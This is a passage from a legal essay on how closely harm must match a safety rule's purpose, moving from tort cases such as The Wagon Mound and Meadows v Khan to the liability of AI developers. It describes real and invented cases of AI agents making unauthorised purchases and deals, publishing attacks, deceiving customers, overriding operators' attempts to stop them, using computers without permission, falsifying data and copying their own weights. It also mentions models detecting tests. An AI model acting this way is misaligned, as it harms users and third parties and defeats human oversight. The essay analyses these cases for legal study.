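Porat can partly answer this, because he thinks that many of the refusals were correct but made for the wrong reason. Under his alternative, there is a strong initial case for liability whenever the breach increased a foreseeable risk and that risk led to the harm. If the breach did not increase the risk, the claim fails, whatever the rule's purpose. The speeding trolley is an easy example, because repeating the journey at the same speed would not lead to more accidents with falling trees.

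In a Connecticut case from 1965, a car had been parked for longer than the permitted ten hours. It allegedly kept a driver and a child from seeing each other, and the driver hit and killed the child. The court held that the time limit was not meant to protect the child. Porat would have said that the breach did not change the danger. If the owner had moved the car, it would have blocked the view somewhere else, and another car might have taken the space.

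He says much the same about a motorcyclist in Montana who swerved and hit a car parked beside a fire hydrant, but Fennell disagrees. People usually park at hydrants because there is nowhere else to park. A driver who obeyed the rule would often have left the street, so the illegally parked car was an extra obstacle and slightly increased the risk of a crash. The increased-risk test is therefore harder to apply than it looks, because the answer depends on what the defendant would otherwise have done. The test also can't explain *Gorris*, because pens do make sheep less likely to go overboard, so under it the owner would have had a strong initial case.

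The test would extend AI developers' liability without making them pay for every harm that follows a breach. A developer that skips a study of whether its model helps novices make a biological weapon probably does not increase the risk that the model will hack into bank accounts, but skipping an open-ended red-teaming exercise could increase both risks.

Porat also gives several reasons for not abandoning the limit altogether.

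- Harm should still have to be foreseeable.
- Courts may restrict liability for reasons of policy, for example because the fear of lawsuits would discourage useful activities or because litigation would cost too much.
- A statute may create a duty that ordinary negligence law would not, and the legislature may want to keep the burden small. It could let employees sue over a missing railing but not visitors, even if this means that some employers do not build one.
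- Sometimes a defendant protects each group separately. If an employer must give safety helmets to its staff, letting visitors sue because they had no helmets does nothing to protect the staff.

If a developer tests for weapons misuse and for misalignment in unrelated exercises, a law that requires only the weapons test gives it no reason to run the misalignment test. Liability for misalignment harm would not give it more reason to run the weapons test either, because running that test would not reduce that liability. Porat's argument therefore does not apply to separate tests like these, since it depends on a precaution that reduces both risks at once.

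### When the extra protection has a cost of its own

Even a shared precaution may be bad for some of the people it protects. Fennell points out that the figures for the railing treat it as a single expense that helps everyone who uses the stairs, and she adds running costs. Suppose a railing costs $800 to build and serves 100 people. It also costs each of them $6, because it blocks their view and spreads viruses. Fifty people at high risk of falling each gain $25 in safety, but the other fifty each gain only $5, which is less than the $6 the railing costs them.

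The high-risk group gains $19 each after running costs, or $950 in total, while the low-risk group loses $1 each, or $50 in total. The railing is still worth building because the total benefit of $900 exceeds the $800 cost. Fennell argues that an employer who fails to build it has not wronged the low-risk group, even though one of them may fall. She makes the same argument about a loaded gun on an office desk. Putting it away would keep it from falling on visitors' toes, but we let people keep heavy paperweights on their desks because the convenience is worth that small risk.

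She proposes a compromise in which the claimant would first show that preventing this kind of harm could plausibly have helped to justify the precaution. The defendant could then avoid liability by proving that the extra cost of preventing it, beyond what the precaution would have cost anyway, was at least as great as the benefit. This would allow more claims than the present purpose test but fewer than the increased-risk test. It also answers the objection that Geistfeld's calculation would make the hunter pay for the broken toe.

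### The arithmetic for an AI evaluation

Suppose a law requires developers to give each new model a computer and a long task, then watch what it does. The legislature wanted to learn whether models would help someone build a weapon, but the same evaluation would also show whether a model breaks into other people's systems on its own. The evaluation and the resulting repairs cost $8 million (all figures here are invented). They reduce expected harm from weapons misuse by $6 million and expected harm from misalignment by $3 million.

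As with the railing, the evaluation is worth running only if we count both benefits. But whether the developer runs it depends on what it expects to pay if it doesn't.

| What the developer must pay for | Expected bill for skipping | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons harm only | $6 million | Skip the evaluation |
| Weapons harm and misalignment harm | $9 million | Run the evaluation |
| Weapons harm, plus a certain fine of $1 million | $7 million | Skip the evaluation |
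| Weapons harm, plus a certain fine of $3 million | $9 million | Run the evaluation |

If developers are liable only for harm from weapons, the developer saves $2 million by skipping the evaluation, and victims of weapons are among those who suffer as a result. Someone who cares only about weapons therefore has a reason to support liability for misalignment harm too.

The result depends on figures that nobody knows. If the evaluation reduced expected weapons harm by $10 million, the developer would run it even under the narrow rule. Estimates of either risk could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Porat accepts that courts cannot know these figures, and sees this as a reason for one rule that works in every case. His later article *Misalignments in Tort Law* (2011) defends the general principle that a defendant's expected liability should equal the foreseeable risk it carelessly created.

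But wider liability can lead to too much caution. Fennell worries about people who take an expensive precaution because they are unsure whether a rule applies to them. This is a weak objection to liability for skipping an evaluation that the law clearly requires. The objection is more serious if the duty is vague, because a developer might delay a useful model to run tests that the legislature never wanted.

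Her point about running costs also matters, because the two kinds of harm share the cost of the evaluation but may need different repairs. Suppose the only way to prevent the $3 million of misalignment harm is to stop the model from doing $4 million worth of useful work. The developer could then argue that it had no duty to prevent that harm. That argument could well be right for minor mistakes, such as wasted computing time, but it is hard to believe for a model that breaks into hospitals.

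### Fines and deliberate choices

A legislature can use fines to make developers run the evaluation without changing who receives compensation. Fennell prefers fines to wider liability for strengthening deterrence because they can be imposed without an accident. Lawsuits from victims of some other danger punish the same breach only haphazardly. But on the invented figures, the fine has to exceed $2 million. SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation would not be enough, and a developer that thought it might escape detection would give even that penalty less weight. Victims of misalignment would also receive nothing from fines, and would have to prove ordinary negligence to be compensated.

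Porat's argument is weakest when a legislature chose narrow liability on purpose. Legislators might have agreed to require an evaluation only if developers would not face claims for every harm it could have prevented. A court that allowed those claims would undo the bargain, even if the economic argument for them was sound. But a court should look for evidence of that bargain, such as a clause restricting civil claims or a rejected amendment that would have allowed them. A list of dangers is weak evidence by itself, because legislators may have written it to decide which tests to require without thinking about who could sue.

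## How closely the harm must match what was foreseen

The woman who fell from the parapet in California failed the purpose test because the court defined the danger as walking into a shaft. She would have passed if the court had defined it as falling into one. Judges have argued about how to describe the risk mostly in ordinary negligence cases, where they have no statute to guide them.

Those cases are a useful guide to safety statutes because the harm-within-the-risk test grew out of the purpose test. *Negligence in the Air* (Hurd and Moore, 2002) traces it to *Gorris v. Scott*. In 1909 the legal scholar Joseph Bingham proposed asking the purpose test's two questions in every negligence case, whether or not the defendant had broken a statute.

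### Section 29 of the Restatement

The main American version of the test, section 29 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, limits liability to "those harms that result from the risks that made the actor's conduct ...", as Reynolds and Scales quote it. Conduct is tortious if a victim can sue for it, as with carelessness. The 2005 draft that Zipursky quotes covered only "physical harms". The final version dropped the word "physical", but it belongs to a volume on physical and emotional harm, so the change probably does little to help someone who has only lost money.

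Steenson (2023) paraphrases the test as whether the harm was "of the same general type" as the harms that made the conduct wrongful. Section 29 does not specify how general the type should be. Suppose a developer carelessly releases an agent, an AI model that can take actions such as making payments, without checking that it buys only what its user has approved. A building manager uses it to order supplies, and the agent buys an unapproved lift part, which fails and injures a passenger. The injury is outside the risk if we describe that risk as wasted money, but within it if we describe it as harm from unapproved purchases.

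The same difficulty arises in deciding which victims were foreseeable. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island R.R.* (1928), a railway employee carelessly helped a passenger carrying a package of fireworks onto a moving train. The fireworks exploded, and Mrs Palsgraf was injured much further down the platform. Cardozo held that the employee had not been careless toward her, because she was too far away to be in any apparent danger. Judge Andrews dissented, arguing that everyone owes the whole world a duty not to threaten other people's safety. Whether Mrs Palsgraf belonged to the group at risk depends on whether that group is described as the people near the train or the people at the station.

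The Restatement's commentary, which Zipursky sets out, leaves much of the choice to the jury. A judge may grant a defendant's request to end a case because the harm was too different from what was foreseen only if no reasonable jury could place that harm among the risks that made the conduct careless. A victim can therefore get past this stage with any reasonable description of those risks that includes the harm, even if the judge would have preferred a narrower one.

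English courts ask whether the harm was foreseeable. The Restatement's drafters thought the two tests were nearly equivalent, but they preferred to talk about risks because it is often unclear what must be foreseeable, to whom and when. Zipursky points out that the tests can lead to different results. Anyone can foresee that a child might drop a gun, yet the hunter in the Restatement's example is not liable for the broken toe. English courts require the harm to be of a foreseeable kind, so they too must decide how broadly to describe it.

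### A fire on the water

That requirement comes from *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Morts Dock & Engineering Company Ltd* (1961), which lawyers call *The Wagon Mound*. The Privy Council, a court of senior British judges, decided the case on appeal from New South Wales. Casebriefs' *Overseas Tankship UK Ltd v Morts Dock Engineering Co Ltd* summarises the accident. Overseas Tankship carelessly spilled furnace oil, which spread to a wharf where Morts Dock was working. Morts' own workers dropped molten metal, which set fire to floating cotton waste. The burning waste ignited the oil, and the fire damaged the wharf.

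The trial judge found that Overseas Tankship could not reasonably have known that furnace oil would burn on water. Morts itself found this so implausible that it argued at trial that the spill must have been petrol. But the oil also congealed on Morts' slipways, the ramps for moving ships in and out of the water, and interfered with their use. Morts did not claim for this slight damage, but the judge had no doubt that the spill had caused it.

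The Australian courts ruled for Morts because of *Re Polemis* (1921), in which dock workers let a board fall into a ship's hold. The fall caused a spark that lit petrol vapour, and the fire destroyed the ship. The English Court of Appeal held the ship's charterers liable for every direct consequence of the workers' carelessness, although nobody could have expected a falling board to cause a spark.

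The Privy Council rejected that rule and dismissed Morts' negligence claim. It held that the damage must be "of such a kind as the reasonable man should have foreseen". It argued in part that the *Polemis* rule treated victims unfairly. If an unforeseeable fire caused two neighbours the same damage, and the oil also fouled one neighbour's slipway, only that neighbour could recover for the fire. The judges also thought it unjust to hold someone liable for a disaster because of a minor lapse that threatened only trivial damage.

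Overseas Tankship won because the judges treated fire as a separate kind of damage. If they had asked whether spilled oil could foreseeably damage a dock, Morts should have won. They gave no explicit reason for choosing the narrower description. They took a sentence from an earlier case that made liability for shock depend on whether injury by shock was foreseeable, and replaced "shock" with "fire".

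A second claim about the burning oil reached the Privy Council a few years later. According to Hurd and Moore, the judges asked whether ignition was foreseeable enough, given how serious the harm would be and how easily the defendant could have prevented it. Under this approach, a remote danger can count if it is grave and easy to avoid, which could help victims of improbable but severe AI accidents.

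### An explosion in a manhole

In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), the House of Lords described a fire much more broadly. Post Office workers in Edinburgh had gone for tea, leaving an open manhole under a tent surrounded by lighted paraffin lamps. Two boys, aged eight and ten, took a lamp down to explore. After they climbed out, the younger boy tripped over the lamp and knocked it into the hole. Some of the paraffin vaporised and exploded, sending a flame about thirty feet up, and the boy fell in and was badly burned.

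The experts agreed that nobody would have expected an explosion, and the Scottish courts rejected the claim for that reason. *Remoteness of Damages* records the arguments on appeal. The boy's lawyer said the foreseeable risk was injury by the lamp. The opposing lawyer accepted that minor burns were foreseeable, but argued that a thirty-foot flame from an explosion was different in kind from anything expected from a small naked flame.

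All five judges in the House of Lords ruled for the boy. Lord Reid said that a defendant is liable even if the damage is much greater than anyone could foresee, and escapes liability only if the damage is different in kind from what was foreseeable. Burns from a broken lamp were foreseeable, and the boy had suffered burns. Lord Jenkins thought the distinction between burning and explosion "too fine to warrant acceptance". Under that distinction, a boy whose clothes caught fire when he spilled a lamp could recover, but a boy whose lamp exploded in his face could not. Lord Pearce warned that "too great precision" would be unfair to victims because accidents can happen in countless ways.

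Lord Reid still accepted a limit. Suppose a manageress carelessly lets children stand near a tea urn, and the ceiling falls, knocks the urn over and scalds them. Her employer would not be liable, because the cause would be the falling ceiling rather than her failure to move the children. In *Hughes*, the injury came from a lamp, which everyone knew could burn a child, even though nobody could have predicted how this one would.

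### A cover in a cauldron

Nine months later, Lord Pearce gave judgment in another case about burns, *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing Company Ltd* (1963), and this time the victim lost in the Court of Appeal. A factory was treating metal parts in a bath of molten sodium cyanide at 800 degrees Celsius. A worker accidentally knocked the bath's asbestos-cement cover into the liquid. Nobody thought this was dangerous, and two men moved closer to look. A minute or two later, the liquid erupted and burned people nearby, including Doughty, who had come to deliver a message.

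Factories in England and the United States had used such covers for more than twenty years. After the accident, the chemical company ICI ran experiments and found that the material produces water when heated above 500 degrees. The water turns to steam and throws the hot liquid out of the bath.

The trial judge awarded Doughty £150. He reasoned that everyone knew some substances would explode in such heat, so the company had to take every possible precaution to make sure nothing that might explode got into the bath. The Court of Appeal reversed. Lord Justice Diplock objected that, on that reasoning, the company would be liable for any explosion, however carefully it had checked what it put in the bath.

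Doughty's lawyer, relying on *Hughes*, argued that a falling cover could foreseeably splash workers with hot liquid, and that the eruption was just a more dramatic way for the liquid to escape and burn someone. The judges disagreed. Lord Pearce used Lord Reid's phrase, calling the eruption "a new and unexpected factor". A splash happens when an object displaces liquid, but this eruption came from a chemical change beneath the surface.

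Diplock also reasoned that the company had not breached its duty to Doughty. That duty was to avoid splashing people, and a splash would have travelled only about a foot. The cover may not have caused a splash at all, and if it did, none of the liquid touched him. Other claims from the accident, including one about a death, were pending the result. A modern court might be less willing to follow the decision, because the Privy Council doubted it in 2004, according to the case index entry *Doughty v Turner Ltd*.

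| Case | Broad description, which favours the victim | Narrow description, which favours the defendant | Description the judges chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Wagon Mound* | Damage to a dock from spilled oil | Damage by fire | Narrow |
| *Hughes* | Burns from a lamp | Injury from an explosion | Broad |
| *Doughty* | Burns from hot liquid leaving the bath | Burns from a chemical eruption | Narrow |

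What people knew about the danger explains these results better than the type of injury does, since both the boy and Doughty suffered burns. People knew that paraffin lamps could start fires, but the defendants could not have known that furnace oil would burn on water or that the cover would make the bath erupt. This explanation is incomplete, because nobody expected the paraffin to explode either.

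One difference between the cases is whether the defendants were careless at all. Given what people knew at the time, the company in *Doughty* could have lowered the cover into the bath on purpose without being careless, whereas the Post Office workers were careless to leave the manhole unguarded, regardless of what happened to the lamp afterwards.

### Whether there is a correct description

Hurd and Moore would not accept any such explanation, because they think there is no correct level of description to find. In one of their examples, someone carelessly winds another person's antique clock too tightly. A passing driver sees this through the window, gets distracted and crashes into the clock owner's car. The person winding the clock had risked all of the following:

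- harm to someone;
- harm to the clock's owner;
- damage to the owner's property;
- damage to the owner's clock;
- a broken spring in the clock.

All five descriptions are accurate. The damage to the car fits "damage to the owner's property" and anything broader, but not "damage to the owner's clock". A court could exclude almost any harm by describing it in enough detail. For example, a speeding driver risks injuring a pedestrian, but there is very little risk that a blue 1997 Ford Taurus will swerve to avoid a nine-year-old and throw the pedestrian onto a stake at 37 miles an hour.

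They consider where a court might look for the right level of description. Ordinary people might describe a risk in similar ways, such as "a loose dog might bite someone". But judges would have to guess what ordinary people think, and a popular description has no special moral authority, just as a common practice can still be careless. A court might instead rely on morality, but it would first have to decide whether the defendant ought to pay, and would then choose a description to match. They think the torts scholar Warren Seavey did this when he wrote that the owner of a vicious dog is liable if it bites someone but not if it clumsily knocks someone down.

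Hurd and Moore concede that the law itself could also supply the description. If a legislature declares it negligent to risk dog bites, a court can check whether the victim suffered one. Hurd and Moore reject this as a general solution because no legislature could list every way of being careless, and any list would also cover some reasonable conduct. For example, the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes ruled that drivers must stop, look and listen at railway crossings. Cardozo later pointed out that getting out of the car to look could be useless or dangerous, because a train might arrive while the driver was getting back in. This objection is much weaker against a single safety statute, since the legislature has to decide what it wants developers to prevent anyway.

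They also doubt that a court can separate the risks that made conduct careless from the others. Their argument is a version of Geistfeld's point that every foreseeable risk adds to the case for a precaution. Suppose a precaution is worth taking if it prevents at least 6 units of expected harm, and two people each fail to take it.

- Anna creates one risk of 5 units and fifteen risks of 1 unit each, for a total of 20.
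- Ben creates one risk of 15 units and five risks of 1 unit each, also for a total of 20.

Anna's largest risk is not enough by itself to make her careless, so her small risks matter. Ben's largest risk is more than enough, and his small risks add up to only 5. A court might therefore make Anna pay if one of her small risks leads to harm, but excuse Ben for the same harm because he also created a much larger danger. Hurd and Moore see no good reason for this difference. They conclude that every risk counts, so any harm a careless person causes is within the risk and the test excludes nothing.

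### The best replies

The complaint is that the choice of description is arbitrary, and pointing out that many legal tests are vague does not answer it. A better reply is that the description should explain why the conduct was careless. The colour of the Ford does not explain why speeding is dangerous, so a court should leave it out. "Harm to someone" is too general because it does not explain what is wrong with overwinding a clock, which is that the spring may break. That danger has nothing to do with a distracted driver.

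A court can check its description by imagining the same events without the feature that made the conduct careless. The Restatement does this by changing the hunter's loaded gun to an unloaded one. The check also gives the results the judges reached in the English cases.

- In *The Wagon Mound*, oil that did not stick to slipways would still have burned.
- In *Hughes*, a battery lamp would not have burned the boy.
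- In *Doughty*, a cover that slid in without any risk of a splash would still have made the bath erupt.

Hurd and Moore acknowledge a similar approach, which asks whether the careless aspect of an act caused the harm. For example, an unlicensed driver may cause a crash that the lack of a licence did not cause. Wright (2003), in *Legal Responsibility*, defends a related limit, under which the harm must result from one of the foreseeable risks materialising. Hurd and Moore answer that a court must still isolate the careless aspect, which they think it cannot do. Their answer is unconvincing in the loaded gun case, but more convincing when conduct is careless for several reasons at once, as when a developer skips an open-ended red-teaming exercise that might have revealed many different dangers.

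An American case, *Petition of Kinsman Transit Co.* (1964), suggests a more practical comparison. Ice knocked a badly moored ship loose, the ship dislodged another, and the two jammed a drawbridge and caused flooding for miles. Judge Friendly, whom Hurd and Moore quote, saw no reason to excuse a defendant from an unlikely, larger loss if it was of "the same general sort" as the likely losses, came from "the same forces" and fell on the same class of people. A court still has some freedom under this approach, but it can compare the forces and the people affected as well as the labels for the harm. In a later case about the same accident, the court rejected claims over cargoes that could not move until the river reopened.

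Hurd and Moore also argue that a broad approach is fair to defendants who were clearly careless. If a loose dog is likely to bite someone, its owner knows he must restrain it, and he has little reason to complain if he has to pay because it buried a neighbour's Ming vase instead. The Privy Council, by contrast, was worried about slight lapses that lead to disaster. A developer that deliberately skips a required safety test is more like the dog's owner. This is a reason for a court to choose a broader description of the risk when more than one is reasonable.

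### What recent incidents make foreseeable

A court would judge a developer by what it could have known when it acted. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes several incidents that would now be relevant. In March 2026, the *New York Times* reported that a man had asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent contacted people connected with the event and negotiated with a Swiss businessman. By morning it had agreed that he would pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. He said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

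A month earlier, a maintainer of a software project had reported that a coding agent wrote and published a personal attack after the project rejected its code. The agent's operator had reportedly given it broad freedom to find bugs, propose code changes, respond to other programmers and write a blog. The operator gave it few instructions and did not review the article before the agent published it.

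Yao bases another example on lawsuits against Character Technologies, which makes AI companions. In it, a companion gradually begins to encourage a vulnerable user to harm themselves, although nobody instructed it to. Yao does not treat the complaints as proof of what happened, but they are still relevant to foreseeability because other developers can learn from them that conversation alone might lead to physical injury.

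These reports describe individual events, so they are very weak evidence of how often agents behave this way. But they make it harder for a developer to claim that nobody could have expected an agent to spend its user's money without permission. The company in *Doughty* could rely on general ignorance about its covers because ICI had not yet done its experiments. A factory that dropped a cover into a bath after reading the results would have had a much weaker defence. A developer's own test results can weaken its defence in the same way. Good results are a weaker defence if the model could detect that it was being tested.

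It is less clear how general a lesson developers should draw. Yao reports an argument that alignment failures are foreseeable as a class, even if nobody can predict a particular one. That may be enough to show that developers should take care, but it is too general to identify which harms they should pay for, because "the model may do something unintended" covers almost any accident involving AI. The trial judge in *Doughty* made a similar mistake when he reasoned from the fact that some substances explode. Yao's own objection is that such a general description does not help a court divide responsibility between the developer and the user.

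Describing the harm in too much detail would be just as unhelpful, since no developer could have predicted an unwanted sponsorship at Davos. A sensible description would mention what the agent could do and how it might misuse that ability. An agent that negotiates for its user might agree to something the user never authorised, and an agent that publishes articles might damage someone's reputation. A developer that sells an agent to control laboratory equipment can also foresee physical injury, although neither 2026 incident involved any. The range of foreseeable harms therefore grows with the agent's tools and permissions.

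A developer could still rely on *Doughty* if the harm came from an ability that nobody had reason to suspect. That argument would be much weaker if the model did something familiar, such as lying or exceeding its permissions, for an unfamiliar reason. The lamp in *Hughes* also behaved unpredictably, but people already knew it was dangerous. According to Yao, California's AB 316 prevents developers and users from relying on an AI system's autonomy as a standalone defence. A developer can still argue that the harm was of an unforeseeable kind.

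### Five difficult cases

In each of these invented cases, a developer breaks a safety rule and a victim can prove that obeying it would have prevented the harm. But the harm differs from what the people who wrote the rule probably had in mind.

- *Fraud.* A law requires developers to test whether their models would help someone build a weapon. A developer skips the test, which would also have exposed its model's tendency to deceive people. An insurance company then uses the model to sell policies, and it lies to customers about what the policies cover in order to meet a sales target. The customers lose money. They need a description as broad as "harm from a deceptive model", because the fraud has nothing to do with weapons.

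- *Three deaths.* A law requires precautions against losing control of a model, but it defines the risk with a magnitude threshold, a minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. A developer ignores the precautions. Its model is running equipment at a chemical plant when it overrides the operators' attempts to stop it, and three people die, far fewer than the threshold. The harm is of the right kind but the wrong size. Lord Reid said that the extent of the damage does not matter, but he was talking about an injury that was worse than expected.

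- *Computing bill.* A developer skips a required test of whether its model uses only the computers it has permission to use. The model runs unauthorised work on a stranger's servers for a month. It damages nothing and injures nobody, but the stranger has to pay an extra $200,000 for computing. The test was meant to detect exactly this behaviour. The difficulty is that the loss is purely financial, like the losses from the delayed cargoes in the *Kinsman* litigation.

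- *Falsified trial.* A developer skips a required red-teaming exercise that would have revealed its model's tendency to alter records. A drug company uses the model to analyse a clinical trial, and the model changes some of the data so that the drug looks safe. Regulators approve the drug, and it injures patients. No rule mentioned medical research or falsified data. The patients could argue that false information from a model can foreseeably injure people, and that this was just an unusual way for it to happen, as in *Hughes*. The developer could reply that the drug company and the regulators should have checked the data.

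- *Leaked weights.* A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. A developer ignores security rules meant to stop outside thieves from taking its weights. No thief comes, but the model sends its own weights to an outside computer. The copy later disables a hospital's equipment and patients are hurt. If the danger was theft, their injuries are outside it, but if the danger was a copy running beyond the developer's control, they are inside. Doughty's lawyer lost a similar argument about hot liquid leaving a bath.

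## Duties to test and report

Most duties on frontier AI developers require them to gather information or report it. Such a duty protects people only if someone acts on the information, whereas a fence around a shaft stops people from falling in even if nobody is paying attention. To apply the purpose test to one of these duties, a court has to ask which dangers the information was supposed to reveal and whom it was supposed to help.

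### A doctor's answer to one question

The leading English case is *Meadows v Khan*. In 2006, Ms Meadows went to her GP practice to find out whether she carried the gene for haemophilia, a condition that stops blood from clotting properly. Dr Khan carelessly led her to believe that she did not, although the blood tests had shown only that she did not have haemophilia herself. She became pregnant four years later, and her son had both haemophilia and autism, which are unrelated. Had she known that she carried the gene, she would have had the foetus tested and ended the pregnancy.

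The parties agreed that Dr Khan had to pay the extra costs of raising a child with haemophilia, but disputed liability for the much larger costs of the child's autism. They had agreed on damages of £9 million for both conditions, or £1.6 million for haemophilia alone, according to Mondaq's *What is the scope of duty in clinical and other professional negligence*. The High Court awarded the larger sum. The Court of Appeal limited the award to haemophilia, calling the autism "a coincidental injury" (quoted in Parklane Plowden's *Scope of Duty of Care*). In 2021 the UK Supreme Court unanimously agreed with the Court of Appeal.

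Most of the lead judgment's six questions, set out earlier, had easy answers. Parents can recover the cost of caring for a disabled child, Dr Khan had breached her duty, correct advice would have prevented the birth, and nothing else, such as remoteness, barred recovery. The scope of her duty decided the case. It covered the risk of having a child with haemophilia, because Ms Meadows had asked about that. The autism costs were not connected closely enough to that risk, because autism can arise in any pregnancy.

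The approach comes from *South Australia Asset Management Corpn v York Montague Ltd*, a House of Lords case from the 1990s that lawyers call *SAAMCO*. It concerned valuers who had carelessly overvalued property for lenders. Suppose a valuer says a building is worth £10 million when it is worth £8 million. A bank lends £9 million against it, which it would not have done if it had known its true value. Property prices then fall, the borrower defaults, and the bank sells the building for £5 million, losing £4 million.

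The bank would have lost nothing without the valuer's mistake, but the valuer does not have to pay the whole £4 million. The court asks what the bank would have lost if the valuation had been correct. A building worth £10 million would have sold for £7 million after the same £3 million fall, so the bank would still have lost £2 million. The valuer therefore pays only the other £2 million.

This comparison, known as the *SAAMCO* counterfactual, differs from the but-for test, in which a court imagines that Dr Khan had given the right answer and Ms Meadows had therefore ended the pregnancy. In the *SAAMCO* counterfactual, the court imagines instead that Dr Khan's actual answer was true. Ms Meadows would then have had a son with autism but without haemophilia, so the autism costs fall outside the duty.

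Ms Meadows argued that this approach did not suit medicine, because doctors have far more knowledge and power than their patients. The court saw no good reason to treat doctors differently. Lord Leggatt thought it unfair to make any professional adviser pay for a loss that the client would have suffered even if the advice had been sound. Hailsham Chambers' *Khan V Meadows Case Note* quotes Lord Burrows, who imagined that the child had been born with autism but without haemophilia. If the mother could recover the autism costs in the real case, it would be hard to refuse them in the imaginary one, even though the child would not have the only condition she had been worried about. This is a good argument, because it shows that the autism claim did not depend on haemophilia.

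### A weapons test that would have revealed a liar

The same reasoning weakens the claim of the insurance customers in the invented fraud case, where the skipped weapons test would also have exposed the model's tendency to deceive people. Even if the model had been useless for building weapons, as a good test result would have suggested, it would still have lied about the policies. The customers' losses therefore appear not to be among the harms that the duty to test is meant to prevent.

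But the customers have a better argument than Ms Meadows had, because the weapons test would have revealed the same tendency that later cost them their money. A test for haemophilia could not have revealed autism, and could have prevented it only by preventing the birth.

Plaintiffs would need evidence that the legislature wanted the test to reveal deception. The design of the test might provide it, as the design of the fence did for Cardozo in *De Haen*. For example, the law might require developers to check whether a model is hiding its abilities from its testers. The developer could reply that the legislature cared about such deception only because it could conceal a weapons risk. On the purpose test alone, I expect most courts would side with the developer.

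That result would give developers a reason not to test. A developer that ran the test, noticed the deception and sold the model to the insurer anyway would be at serious risk of liability for ordinary negligence because it knew about the danger, while one that never ran the test could say it didn't know. Organisations already have reasons to avoid bad news. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research on Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster which found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. The customers' best response is to argue that selling a model without checking whether it lies was careless in itself, whatever the statute required.

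### The breast implant inspections

Ms Meadows got her information directly from the doctor, but people injured by an AI model have usually never seen a test result and may not know that anyone tested the model. European courts considered people in a similar position after the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants it had filled with cheap industrial silicone.

EU law required a "notified body" to check PIP's quality system before the company could sell the implants. Notified bodies are certification organisations, mostly private, that a member state has put forward as competent to do this work. PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, which made eight announced visits between 1998 and 2008 but never examined the implants or PIP's business records. French authorities uncovered the fraud in 2010, and PIP became insolvent. Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received PIP implants in Germany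 in 2008, had them removed and sued TÜV for €40,000.

The German judges asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, what the inspections were for. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (*Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017*), the court replied that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits or examine products. But it had to be alert, and if evidence suggested that a product might break the rules, it had to take all the steps necessary to deal with the problem.

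The court also held that the notified body's involvement was meant to protect the people who would use the products. Even so, EU law did not give those people a right to damages. The directive did not mention the civil liability of notified bodies, and the court thought that a requirement to carry liability insurance was not enough to imply it. That left the question to national law. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen's *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach* calls the distinction between a duty to protect patients and the patients' right to sue "somewhat artificial". Still, the distinction shows that proving a duty was meant to protect people may not be enough to establish their right to damages.

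Ms Schmitt lost in June 2017, when Germany's highest civil court held that TÜV had not broken its duties, because she had not shown that it knew or should have known about the fraud before her operation. French law has no equivalent of the protective purpose requirement, so the French courts did not need to discuss it, but they still disagreed about breach. In 2013 a court in Toulon held TÜV liable and ordered interim payments of about €3,000 to each claimant, including 1,599 patients. An appeal court reversed that decision in 2015, and in January 2017 the Toulon court held TÜV liable again in a case with more than 20,000 claimants.

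The question of purpose came up again in Germany in the Bundesgerichtshof's *Urteil VII ZR 151/18* (2020). A health insurer wanted TÜV to reimburse the €50,287.15 it had spent on further operations for 26 women. The lower court had rejected the claim without deciding whether TÜV had done anything wrong, because it thought the inspection rules did not protect patients in a way that allowed them to sue.

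The Bundesgerichtshof disagreed. Under section 823(2) of the civil code, protecting individuals need not be a rule's main purpose, but it must be more than a side effect of obeying the rule. A right to damages must also make sense within the liability system as a whole. The court pointed out that a notified body had to be independent of the manufacturer, supervise it continuously and withdraw certificates when necessary, and that these duties served patients as well as the manufacturer.

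The judges were also concerned that if a manufacturer could sue an inspector for being too strict, but patients could not sue the inspector for being too lax, the inspector would have a reason to go easy on the manufacturer. The court sent the case back for a decision on whether TÜV had broken its duties, so it did not find TÜV liable.

### The barge that passed its inspection

The Dutch Supreme Court was much less sympathetic to victims in *Duwbak Linda* (2004), the case about a ship's certificate mentioned earlier. *De relativiteit van wettelijke normen* (Den Hollander, 2016) describes it in detail. The *Linda*, a barge, sank one night in a gravel pit on the river Maas, damaging dredging equipment belonging to a company called Van Hasselt. Poor maintenance had let the bottom plates corrode. A private inspector and a state inspector had examined the barge a little over a year earlier, and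 the state had renewed its certificate.

The court said that a judge must look at a rule's purpose to decide whom it protects, from which damage, and from which ways of causing that damage. It accepted that the inspection rules were "of course" partly meant to prevent accidents. But it held that the duty to inspect carefully did not protect the property of third parties, because otherwise inspectors would be liable to an almost unlimited group of people for losses that were often impossible to foresee. The certificate did not guarantee that the barge was safe, and the barge's owner remained responsible for maintaining it. The court did not think the barge's age of 32 years mattered, although it was a reason to inspect the barge more carefully.

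This is hard to accept as an account of the rule's purpose. If an inspection is meant to prevent accidents, the people whose property is damaged in accidents seem to be exactly the people it protects. The worry about unlimited liability is more convincing, but it is a reason to restrict liability whatever the rule's purpose. Den Hollander thinks the main influence on the court was that nothing in the legislation indicated that it protected individual interests, though he accepts that fear of too many claims may have played a part.

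Scholars also disagree about which kinds of damage the decision covers. The sinking did not injure anyone, and den Hollander reports that one scholar thinks the judgment covers only pure financial loss. Den Hollander thinks it covers all kinds of damage, including injury.

The wording of the rules partly explains why the Dutch and German results differed. The medical devices directive repeatedly mentioned the health and safety of patients, whereas the shipping rules referred to safe navigation in general. An AI law that requires inspections "to promote safe innovation" would leave victims in much the same position as Van Hasselt.

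### Outside evaluators of AI models

Kierans and colleagues note that checking the safety of frontier models is largely up to developers or the outside evaluators they hire. Courts do not appear to have decided whether such an evaluator is liable to people whom a model injures. The inspection cases suggest that liability would depend on the evaluator's role.

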